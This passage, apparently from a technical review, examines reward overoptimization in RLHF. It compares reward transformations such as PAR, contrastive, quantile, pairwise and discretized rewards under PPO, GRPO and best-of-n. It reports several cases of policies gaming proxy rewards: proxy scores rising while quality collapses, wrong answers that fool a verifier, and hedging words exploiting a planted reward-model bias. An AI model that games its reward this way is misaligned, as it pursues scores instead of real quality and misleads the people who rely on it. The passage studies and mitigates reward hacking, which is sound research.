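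Several functions with PAR's general shape did about equally well, including tanh, a fitted polynomial, and sigmoids that first multiply the centered score by 2 or 3. The steepest of these sigmoids reaches 0.95 at a centered score of about 1, while the ordinary sigmoid reaches it at about 3. The exact point where the reward levels off therefore made little difference within this range. This mildly supports the outlier explanation, although all of these functions flatten the reward at quite ordinary scores.

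At the same distance far above their references, LSC and PAR have almost the same slope, but LSC's reference, the 85th percentile, is higher. For scores well above both references, LSC's slope is therefore about 2.8 times PAR's if the standard deviation is 1 and about 8 times if it is 2. This gives a policy trained with LSC a stronger incentive to keep raising scores past the reference, which may be why LSC declined to 47.6 percent while PAR did not, although LSC also differs from PAR in having no lower bound. LSC's best checkpoint was no worse than PAR's.

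### One reference response or none

By default, PAR averages over ten reference responses per prompt, but using only one gave similar proxy rewards and win rates throughout training. PAR can therefore tolerate noise in the reference, and using fewer references reduces the amount of sampling and scoring. A sigmoid limits how much one unusual reference can change the reward, whereas the log-sigmoid in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments does not.

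Without a reference, the reward is the sigmoid of the raw score. This version performed much worse, even though it has the same bounds as PAR. The uncentered log-sigmoid had failed in the same way in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

PAR and the raw-score run with a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.1) had similar average proxy rewards, but PAR had a consistently higher win rate, so it did more than reduce the average score. Because PAR also centers rewards, this comparison doesn't show why it won more often. PAR may have avoided badly overrated responses, or it may, like LSC, have spread its improvements more evenly across prompts, which raises the win rate even when the reward model is right.

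### The critic as a rival explanation

Fu and colleagues also argue that large rewards make the return, the total reward still to come, harder for PPO's critic to predict, and that the critic's errors then destabilize the policy updates. This explanation does not depend on errors in the reward model. Their training plots show a much steadier critic loss with PAR than with raw scores.

The comparison of critic losses is less informative because the loss is a squared error in the units of the reward. Dividing every reward and every prediction by 10 divides the loss by 100 without making the predictions any better. The sigmoid shrinks every difference between two scores at least fourfold, which by itself reduces the squared difference at least 16-fold. The share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on scale.

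The critic's initialization gives another reason for doubt. Fu and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, so at the end of a response it already outputs something close to the raw score, apart from the length penalty. With PAR it has to learn a new scale. This initially favored the raw-score run, but the critic also has to predict the final score from unfinished responses, which may become harder as the policy's writing gets stranger.

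The January 2026 version adds two theorems about variance to support this account. The first assumes a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The PPO runs used a factor of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands.

In this setting the gap is easy to close for the learned reward. PAR gives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each response, so its variance is at most 1/4, whatever the discount factor. The rest of the return is KL penalties, which the sigmoid does not bound. With a coefficient of 0.005, a response whose log-probability ratio adds up to 50 nats incurs a total penalty of 0.25. Under PAR, a response that scores the same as its reference gets 0.5 and can gain at most another 0.5, so this penalty is half the largest possible gain. A policy trained on raw scores could gain several points for the same penalty.

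Gradient variance also has to be compared with the size of the gradient. Dividing all advantages by 10 reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of 100 and its mean by a factor of 10, so the direction of the update is as uncertain as before. Fu and colleagues' implementation also normalizes advantages, limits how much one PPO update can change the policy, and clips the norm of the gradient, which already reduces the effect of large rewards. Results about variance can show how reliably training follows the proxy reward, but not whether following it improves the responses.

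The critic account does not easily explain the results of the other baselines. Meanstd keeps rewards centered near zero with a standard deviation near 1, and Clip keeps them within one standard deviation of the mean. Neither should give the critic very large targets relative to recent rewards, but both policies collapsed. The uncentered sigmoid also did badly, even though it keeps rewards between 0 and 1.

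Proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell, which is further evidence that critic errors do not explain the decline well. If the critic had become useless, PPO would probably have had trouble raising the reward. Instead, PPO successfully optimized a misleading objective. Critic errors could still have made the decline more erratic or caused it to happen earlier.

### GRPO removes the critic but also limits outliers

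GRPO offers a way to test this, because it has no critic. In its original form, it computes the advantage of each response in a group as

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.

Fu and colleagues ran GRPO with groups of five on UltraFeedback. Raw scores and Minmax gave similar results because a linear change to the scores cancels out of GRPO's formula. PAR was slightly better toward the end of training. None of the three policies showed the collapse that occurred under PPO.

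The run does not establish that the critic caused the PPO collapse. The 2026 version describes the curves as showing training before any collapse, so longer training might have produced one. GRPO also differs from PPO in how far it moves the policy in one epoch, and a policy that had moved less would be less overoptimized.

GRPO's formula also limits the influence of extreme scores, so the run removes two possible causes at once. Suppose four responses score 0 and the fifth scores 10. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 4, and the fifth response has an advantage of 2. If it scores 1,000 instead, its advantage is still 2. The formula in Fu and colleagues' appendix divides by n when calculating the variance, so the limit for a group of n responses is √(n − 1), or 2 for a group of five. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which gives a limit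 of (n − 1)/√n, or 1.79 for a group of five.

GRPO's normalization also removes most of PAR's effect on good responses. If five responses have centered scores of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, the sigmoid shrinks the gap between best and worst from 0.8 to 0.026, about 31-fold. In PPO this greatly reduces the incentive to prefer the best response. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the best response's advantage is 1.28 with PAR, compared with 1.41 for raw scores. If PAR works mainly by slowing training on prompts with good answers, it should therefore help less under GRPO. The small difference that Fu and colleagues found fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because there was no collapse to prevent.

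GRPO doesn't always prevent overoptimization. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. During GRPO training, the share of answers that an imperfect verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same pattern occurred in all five repetitions and when training started from a different model.

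Those runs show that a severe collapse can happen without an unstable critic or outlying rewards. They had no critic, and the verifier only accepted or rejected each answer, so no score could be extreme. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training, so the policy did not need to discover a rare exploit. However, a verifier that often accepts the same kind of wrong answer differs from a learned reward model with a continuous score, and each run used only 320 sampled responses.

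Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as widely used, omits the division by the standard deviation. It would allow a cleaner test because it has no critic and no automatic limit on outliers. Researchers could train one policy on raw scores, one on PAR and one on raw scores divided by a constant, then compare them at equal KL divergence. If the raw-score policy still collapsed, the critic could not be the cause. The run with divided scores would show how much of PAR's benefit comes from smaller rewards.

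### Changes between versions and independent tests

The first version of the PAR study, from February 2025, reported experiments on Llama3-8B as well as Gemma2-2B. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Llama policy trained with PAR kept a win rate above 60 percent from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but showed signs of reward hacking near the end of the first epoch. Fu and colleagues suspected that this was due to how fast the sigmoid approaches its upper bound. PAR's resistance to reward hacking through two epochs therefore did not hold for every model and dataset.

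That version's abstract also claimed a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods on AlpacaEval, but after one epoch PAR led Minmax by only 3.8 points on the length-controlled win rate and 4.4 points on the ordinary one. The February version based its case on three principles: rewards should be bounded, grow quickly at first and then level off, and depend on centered scores. The theorems in the 2026 version focus more on stable training, but the main results still concern when the policies collapse.

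Few other researchers have published tests of PAR. Zhang and Ranganath's sigmoid reward has the same formula as PAR with one reference, and it had no consistent advantage over raw scores in their PPO runs. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PAR by name, but it used GRPO and included PAR as a baseline for its own method, which replaces responses that would push the policy in unusual directions.

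They trained two Qwen3 models on Anthropic's data with rewards from ArmoRM, an open reward model, and had another language model judge the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO nearly doubled the scores of the supervised models, which were below 0.45, to 0.835 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.867 for the one with 4 billion. PAR raised these scores to 0.849 and 0.876. Ordinary GRPO did not collapse here or in Fu and colleagues' run, so neither experiment could show whether PAR prevents collapse under GRPO.

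Even these small gains may have little to do with the sigmoid. The average ArmoRM scores Zhou and colleagues report are small, rising from 0.051 before training to about 0.084 afterwards. For score differences of up to 0.1, a sigmoid differs from a straight line by less than 0.1%, and GRPO cancels linear changes to the reward. Unless they scaled up the scores before applying PAR, the two methods should have been almost identical.

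The mathematics experiments show how much equivalent methods can differ by chance. Rewards were either 0 or 1, and any strictly increasing transformation of two values is effectively linear, so PAR should again match ordinary GRPO if every response in a group has the same references. PAR's average accuracy was 0.48 points lower than GRPO's with the smaller model and 0.19 points higher with the larger one.

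Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. In the dialogue task, they gave the group's lowest reward to responses that had scored above the group's mean, and its highest reward to those that had scored below. This put responses in the wrong order without creating scores outside the original range. With 5 percent of the rewards corrupted, PAR's average proxy score after training was 0.0824 and ordinary GRPO's was 0.0826. With 10 percent corrupted, the scores were 0.0814 and 0.0808. PAR gave no clear protection against wrong ordering, but the scores were too small to show whether a sigmoid that actually flattened high rewards would have done better.

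## Controlled experiments: contrastive, quantile, pairwise and discretized rewards

PAR both compares a response with base-policy responses and limits the reward, so we can't tell from its results which change matters. Other methods make only one of these changes or discard a different part of the score's scale. Some of them seem to improve policies without treating very high scores differently.

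### Contrastive rewards: comparison without a limit

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract the average score of k base-policy responses to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, y_j), for j = 1 to k.

Contrastive rewards center each score on an averaged reference, which neither limits high scores nor changes the optimal policy. If they prevented overoptimization, limiting high scores would be unnecessary, and the benefit would have to come from easier training.

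Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO on Anthropic's conversations, on summaries of Reddit posts and on a safety dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of ordinary PPO policies, and human annotators judged the pairs that GPT-4 called a tie or judged differently when the responses swapped places. With five references, wins exceeded losses by 17.7 percentage points for harmlessness, 28 for summaries and 6.1 for safety. For helpfulness, the paper gives both 18.5 and 23 points for what appears to be the same comparison, and its percentages for summaries add up to 103. Harmlessness, summaries and helpfulness had about 100 prompts each, so their leads have standard errors of 7 to 9 points.

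Contrastive rewards probably helped, but the experiment provides little evidence about overoptimization. Shen and colleagues chose each policy's checkpoint by its proxy reward on validation prompts, and their main results compare finished policies instead of tracking proxy and gold reward during training.

They also changed the size of the rewards. The usual implementation divides rewards by their running standard deviation, which they found slowed learning. They instead multiplied the contrastive reward by

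λ = (running mean of raw scores) / (running mean of contrastive rewards).

If the raw mean is 8 and the contrastive mean is 2, λ is 4, and the effective KL penalty falls to a quarter. Early in training the policy still resembles the base policy, so the contrastive mean is close to zero and λ can be very large. Its value also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the raw scores. If the PPO baseline kept the usual division, the two runs optimized the policy with very different strength.

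The paper's theoretical argument assumes that every score is 0 or 1, so it does not involve extreme scores. Let c₀ be the chance that a bad response scores 1, and c₁ the chance that a good one scores 0. Shen and colleagues show that the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, and conclude that the method gives less weight to prompts where the reward model is unreliable. But raw scores already have this property. If both error rates are 0.2, a good response scores 1 with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so their average scores differ by 0.6 with or without the contrastive subtraction.

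A more likely benefit is that rewards become easier for the critic to predict. Suppose two responses to one prompt score −4 and −2, two responses to another score 4 and 6, and the critic has learned only to predict the overall average of 1. The advantages are −5 and −3 on the first prompt and 3 and 5 on the second. On average the updates still favor the better response, but any single update on the first prompt lowers the probability of whichever response the policy sampled. If the references score −3 and 5, the contrastive rewards are −1 and 1 on both prompts. Shen and colleagues found that their method helped most on prompts where the base policy scored badly, which fits this account.

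The number of references mattered too. With one reference instead of five, the lead over PPO was only 2.9 points for helpfulness and 3 for summaries. PAR, which applies a sigmoid, was much less sensitive to this number.

### Quantile rewards: position among base-policy responses

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace a score by the share of base-policy responses that score no higher:

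q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from the base policy.

A response that outscores 90 percent of the base policy's responses gets 0.9, whether it leads the next one by 0.01 or by 1,000. For continuous scores, the base policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The sum Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy then has a known value,

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1),

and the method, QRPO, can fit the optimal policy by regression on single responses, with the loss

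(q(x, y) − β log Z − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])².

Quantiles protect against rare outliers much more strongly than an ordinary bound. The optimal policy can increase a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β)/Z, which is very nearly 1/β. At β = 0.1 this limit is 10, compared with about 22,000 for a reward that is only bounded between 0 and 1. In the earlier toy case with one extreme score, the bad response gets a quantile of 1 and the better one 0.9999. Even at β = 0.005, where PAR's optimal policy almost always produces the bad response, the optimal policy for quantile rewards would produce it only 0.02 percent of the time.

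Quantile rewards also erase differences between prompts in how widely scores vary. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy moves about 1.3 nats from the base policy on every prompt, even where the reward model gives all responses nearly the same score. With raw, normally distributed scores at the same β, it would move 50 nats on a prompt where the standard deviation is 1, and 0.005 nats where it is 0.01.

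Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three other methods that fit a policy to a fixed set of responses, training 225 models with each. DPO and SimPO train only on which of two responses scored higher. REBEL trains on the difference between the two raw scores, which makes it the most useful comparison here. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and the average score from ArmoRM, the reward model used for training.

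| Model and data | Win rate, REBEL | Win rate, QRPO | ArmoRM score, REBEL | ArmoRM score, QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 46.3 | 50.6 | 0.1937 | 0.1972 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.5 | 49.8 | 0.1487 | 0.1504 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 40.7 | 44.4 | 0.1864 | 0.1886 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.5 | 38.8 | 0.1457 | 0.1469 |

QRPO had a higher win rate than REBEL in all four settings, but it also had a higher proxy reward. If REBEL's policies had been exploiting undeserved scores, they should have had higher proxy reward and lower quality than QRPO's. QRPO seems to have optimized the same reward model better.

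A coding experiment supports this reading. The reward was the share of test cases a program passed, so no score could be extreme, yet QRPO solved 32.7 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for REBEL.

Matrenok and colleagues also looked for length bias, a tendency of the trained policy to favor longer responses. They found it with DPO and SimPO, but much less with QRPO and REBEL. REBEL uses unbounded score differences, so neither the quantile nor its upper limit can explain why both methods show less bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that ArmoRM's scores contain a correction for length, which a method loses when it uses only which response in each pair won.

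These experiments are a weak test of overoptimization, because training on a fixed set of responses gives a policy little chance to find and reinforce new exploits. The quantiles were also coarse. The best Magpie-Air models used a single reference response, so the reward was 1 for matching or beating it and 0 otherwise, and the UltraFeedback models used three. With so few references, a policy that improves a lot soon beats all of them. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles then become less informative and suggest updating the reference policy.

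### How normalization magnifies small differences

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to score differences that are too small, which is nearly the opposite of the outlier explanation. They trained image generators with GRPO. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the colors became oversaturated.

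Wang, Li and colleagues explain that reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt, so GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation. They call the result an "illusory advantage".

Suppose four responses score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best has less than a 51 percent chance of beating the worst. The mean is 3.015 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The table compares this group with two others.

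| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.20 | −0.70, −0.58, −0.45, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Score differences of 0.01 and 10 produce the same advantages. Because this division also rescales the effective KL penalty, the penalty is 1,000 times weaker, relative to the raw scores, when the differences are 0.01 than when they are 10.

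A tight group's advantages are as large as any other group's, which is a problem when the group contains almost no information. Wang, Li and colleagues infer that tight groups cause disproportionately large updates, because the gradient they derive contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. But the distances from the mean shrink along with σ, which cancels the effect.

If the small differences were pure noise, most of their effect would cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias would not. If a slightly darker image always scores 0.01 higher, then darkness determines the whole advantage in every group where nothing else differs. Normalization can therefore turn a small, broad error into a strong incentive without any extreme scores. That makes normalization a plausible cause of overoptimization under GRPO, though it can't explain collapses under PPO with raw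 scores.

The proposed remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group with a separate model trained to pick the better of two. An image's reward is its win rate,

w_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ 1[image i beats image j], over all j ≠ i,

where G is the number of images. A win rate can't exceed 1, so an image that wins by an enormous margin gains nothing extra. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that clipping the advantages would only make the updates smaller, leaving the policy to chase the same unreliable differences.

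However, the method still divides the win rates by their standard deviation. Any group of four in a consistent order gets the same four advantages, no matter how close the responses are (see the last column of the table). In the third group, win rates enlarge the gap between the second and third responses from 0.12 to 0.89. Computing win rates from the original scores would therefore not remove the magnification.

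Wang, Li and colleagues report less reward hacking and a 5.84 percent overall improvement on UniGenBench, a benchmark they built themselves. Their method changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so the gain doesn't show that discarding the size of the scores helped. The pairwise model may be a better judge of similar images, and its mistakes may be less consistent, so that they cancel out instead of all favoring darker pictures.

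### Discretized rewards: treating close scores as ties

A more direct fix for magnified differences is to give close scores the same reward. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", and the reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, gets −18.8. The two correct answers differ by 18 points, so oversensitivity can evidently involve large differences as well as tiny ones.

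To decide which scores to merge, Viswanathan and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2 percent of the reward model's units, which makes the score vary a little from one pass to the next. The standard deviation of those scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Treating the two scores as independent and normal, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, they calculate

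P(|r₁ − r₂| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − μ₁ + μ₂)/s) − Φ((−Δ − μ₁ + μ₂)/s), with s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the largest difference that counts as a tie. A clustering algorithm then groups the responses so that every pair in a cluster has a probability above a threshold p*. The reward is the cluster's rank.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 3, two responses 4 points apart have a probability of 0.92, so they can share a cluster. Two responses 8 points apart have a probability of 0.68, which is below p*, so they can't. In the group with scores from 3.00 to 3.03, any reasonable setting would put all four responses in one cluster, so every advantage would be zero.

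A tolerance of 10 points is large, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a 10-point lead means a 99.995 percent chance of winning. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the tolerances using 13 handwritten prompts, and more dropout passes did not improve performance. The tolerance may therefore matter more than the estimate of uncertainty.

They first tested the clustering on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where many prompts have several correct answers. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs in which a correct answer clearly outscores a wrong one. Specificity is the share of pairs of equally good answers whose scores differ by at most 10 percent of the spread for that prompt. The clipping baseline clips the 20 percent of scores in the tails. All figures are percentages.

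| Reward model | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clipped | Specificity, clustered | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| GRM | 41.4 | 33.9 | 78.5 | 97.0 | 82.6 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 | 33.1 | 56.0 | 93.3 | 85.4 |

Clipping barely improves specificity, since most of the unwarranted differences lie between ordinary scores. Clustering does improve specificity, but it lowers the benchmark's accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. Accuracy falls from 99.0 to 74.5 percent for Skywork V1 and from 83.3 to 35.3 percent for GRM.

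### A deliberately planted broad error

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained reward models with a known fault. Most of the preference pairs contained one response that followed its instructions and one that did not, both in the same style. The rest contained a confident response and an equally correct one full of words like "possibly" and "maybe", with the hedged one marked as better. These misleading pairs made up 10 percent of the data for one reward model and 20 percent for the other.

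With 20 percent, GRPO on raw scores first improved instruction-following and then made it worse, while the policy used more and more hedging words. An early version of the policy answered a riddle about somewhere easy to get into and hard to leave with "possibly a nightclub" but most likely a casino. Later versions put "possibly" in nearly every clause. With clustered rewards, the policy settled on a sensible answer and kept most of its ability to follow instructions. With 10 percent, training on raw scores harmed instruction-following less.

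This is the clearest demonstration so far that a broad error can cause overoptimization by itself. The researchers introduced the error deliberately, it applies to good and bad responses alike, and GRPO limits the influence of any extreme score.

Clipping did well when 10 percent of the pairs were misleading and very badly when 20 percent were. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping may sacrifice the main goal when the stylistic bonus is large. For example, suppose that following the instructions adds 2 points and hedging adds 1.

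| Response | Raw score | With a ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1 | 1 |
| Right, confident | 2 | 1 |
| Right, hedged | 3 | 1 |

With the ceiling, a policy can earn the full reward by hedging, even if it gets the task wrong. Their clipping was less drastic, but it could have had a weaker form of the same effect. Clustering can instead remove the bonus for hedging, as long as the tolerance is larger than the change in reward from hedging and smaller than the change from a correct answer.

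The paper's theory assumes such a tolerance by supposing that quality comes in distinct levels and that errors are always smaller than half the distance between adjacent levels. A threshold halfway between the levels then separates them perfectly. Under that assumption, raw scores also never rank a worse response above a better one, so optimizing them could waste training on style but could not make the optimal policy worse than the base policy. The decline in the experiment implies that the bonus was sometimes big enough to outweigh a mistake, or that hedging was easier to learn and the policy lost other abilities while learning it.

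### Results with real reward models

For a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against four existing reward models, with three runs for each setting. They evaluated the policies on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions. Answers on all three benchmarks can be checked, but training used only the reward models' scores. Clustering clearly improved results in 10 of 24 comparisons and clearly worsened them in none.

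The KL penalty made about as much difference as the clustering did. The table shows the results averaged over the three benchmarks, first for all four reward models and then without ArmoRM.

| KL coefficient | Raw scores | Clustered | Raw, without ArmoRM | Clustered, without ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.1 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 65.0 |
| 0.05 | 60.3 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 68.0 |

Raising the penalty coefficient improved the raw-score policies by 11 points, slightly more than clustering did at the lower coefficient. At the higher coefficient, clustering's advantage came entirely from ArmoRM. Without ArmoRM, clustering did slightly worse than raw scores, mostly because of one failed run in which the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question.

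Clustering may therefore have helped partly by weakening optimization, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with tied rewards. This is most likely for ArmoRM, whose scores for the Wimbledon answers all lie between 0.03 and 0.09. The tolerance for that model is 0.08, so many groups may have had few distinct rewards left. On IFEval, the clustered ArmoRM policies scored 77.8 and 80.0, close to the 77.5 scored before this training. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence would show how much of the benefit remains.

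### Large scores, small differences and differences between prompts

The table sorts the methods by what they do to the score before any normalization by GRPO.

| Method | Limits very high scores | Removes small differences | Puts prompts on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | No | No | Zero point only |
| Quantile, many references | Yes | No, can enlarge them | Yes |
| Quantile, one to three references | Yes | Many of them | Yes |
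| Pairwise win rates | Yes | No, can enlarge them | Yes |
| Clipping the tails | Yes | Only in the tails | No |
| Discretized | Yes | Yes | Largely |

Limiting very high scores does not by itself explain which methods succeed. Contrastive rewards beat ordinary PPO without limiting them, and clipping the tails, which does limit them, failed badly against a strong stylistic bonus. Removing small score differences was not essential either, given the reported gains from pairwise win rates. Several of these methods probably help by making rewards easier to learn from, which can improve a policy even if the reward model has no outliers.

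The planted-error experiment gives stronger evidence because the fault is known, and removing differences of ordinary size helped there. But discretization also replaces scores with ranks, which limits extreme scores. Giving each cluster the average of its raw scores instead of its rank would separate the two effects. An isolated score of 1,000 would then keep its full size, while close scores would still become ties. If PPO with this reward avoided overoptimization at the same KL divergence where PPO with raw scores overoptimized, the damage must have come from small differences.

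## Evidence from ranks: best-of-n selection and errors among top-ranked responses

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of scores, so it separates order from size more cleanly than discretization does. If gold reward still falls as n grows, the reward model must be ranking responses in the wrong order.

### Why transformations leave the choice unchanged

Suppose three responses to a prompt have centered scores of 2, 4 and 12. PAR and LSC both preserve that order, so best-of-3 keeps the third response, and would still keep it if its score were 4.1 or 1,000. The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation of a single reward, as long as all responses to the prompt get the same one. But transforming two rewards before adding them can change the order of the totals.

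A hard ceiling can change which response is chosen by creating ties. A ceiling of 5 gives scores of 2, 4 and 5, so the third response is still chosen. A ceiling of 3 gives 2, 3 and 3, and the choice between the last two depends on how the method breaks ties. Rounding can also create ties. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in language model training, the sigmoid of any centered score above about 6.2 rounds to 1.

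Without ties, the KL divergence of best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, whatever the reward model. Selecting by raw scores and selecting by PAR give exactly the same policy, so there is no difference in KL divergence to correct for.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and the same gold and proxy reward models as in their PPO experiments. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, they fit the gold reward by

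R(d) = d(a − bd).

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaked at 2.5 nats (n ≈ 32) would therefore lose its whole gain by 10 nats (n ≈ 60,000). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. The coefficient b, which produces the decline, shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger, so overoptimization is worst for small reward models.

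One prompt in the paper's appendix is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a reward model with 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.897 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.900 | 0.27 |
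| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado response scores 0.66 points higher than the sponge response, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives it only a 66 percent chance of being preferred. The right answer loses even though none of these scores is extreme. The gold scores on this prompt fall and then rise again, and Gao and colleagues note that the clean curve appears only after averaging over many prompts.

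Replacing every proxy score in this experiment with its rank would leave the gold curve unchanged, so overoptimization does not require extremely large scores. But the best-of-n result does not rule out rare responses that the reward model wrongly ranks first as a cause. If such a response makes up a fraction p of the base policy's output, best-of-n selects it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For one response in 10,000, that is 0.3 percent at n = 32, 10 percent at n = 1,000 and 99.8 percent at n = 60,000. A decline that starts at a small n must therefore come from responses that are fairly common.

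### What best-of-n leaves open about PPO

PPO uses the size of the scores, so a response that scores 1,000 produces a much larger update than one that scores 5, unless normalization or clipping prevents this. Best-of-n removes this effect, so it can show that overoptimization can occur without it, but not how much the effect adds when it is present.

PPO could also find extreme scores that best-of-n is very unlikely to encounter. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, so even with n = 60,000, a response with a base probability of one in a billion stays below one in 10,000. PPO changes the policy in small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

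When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it then reached a higher peak gold reward. If large undeserved scores caused most of the overoptimization in PPO, we might expect PPO to peak lower than best-of-n, which ignores the size of scores. The higher peak is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the methods differ in many other ways and these reward models may not have produced extreme scores.

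### Later best-of-n results

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, using n up to 12,500 and deliberately mislabelling a quarter of the preference pairs in some runs. They also trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways. Taking the lowest score prevented the decline, as did taking the mean and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Taking the plain mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

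Best-of-n uses only the order of the combined scores, not their size, so these improvements must come from a better order. Extreme scores from individual reward models could still have mattered, because one very high score can raise a bad response's mean above all the others. Using the lowest score prevents this unless all five reward models make the same mistake.

*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block (2026), reports the largest collapse, on tasks with checkable answers. They sampled responses from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and selected among them with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method at its best n and at n = 512.

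| Task | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Typicality only, best n | Typicality only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong. No policy was being trained, so an unstable critic or an oversized update can't explain this. These high-scoring wrong answers can't have been extremely rare, since 512 samples contained one for nearly every prompt.

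For the typicality columns, Yu and colleagues selected responses without using the reward model's score. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary GSM8K responses, then selected the response with the smallest prediction error. This beat selection by score on all three tasks. The responses that the reward model ranked first were apparently unusual in content, whether or not their scores were unusually high.

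Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, compared best-of-n, which uses only the ranks of the scores, with weighting each response by exp(r/β), which uses the size of the scores and approximates the optimal policy for raw scores. They sampled 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Under both methods, the peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy.

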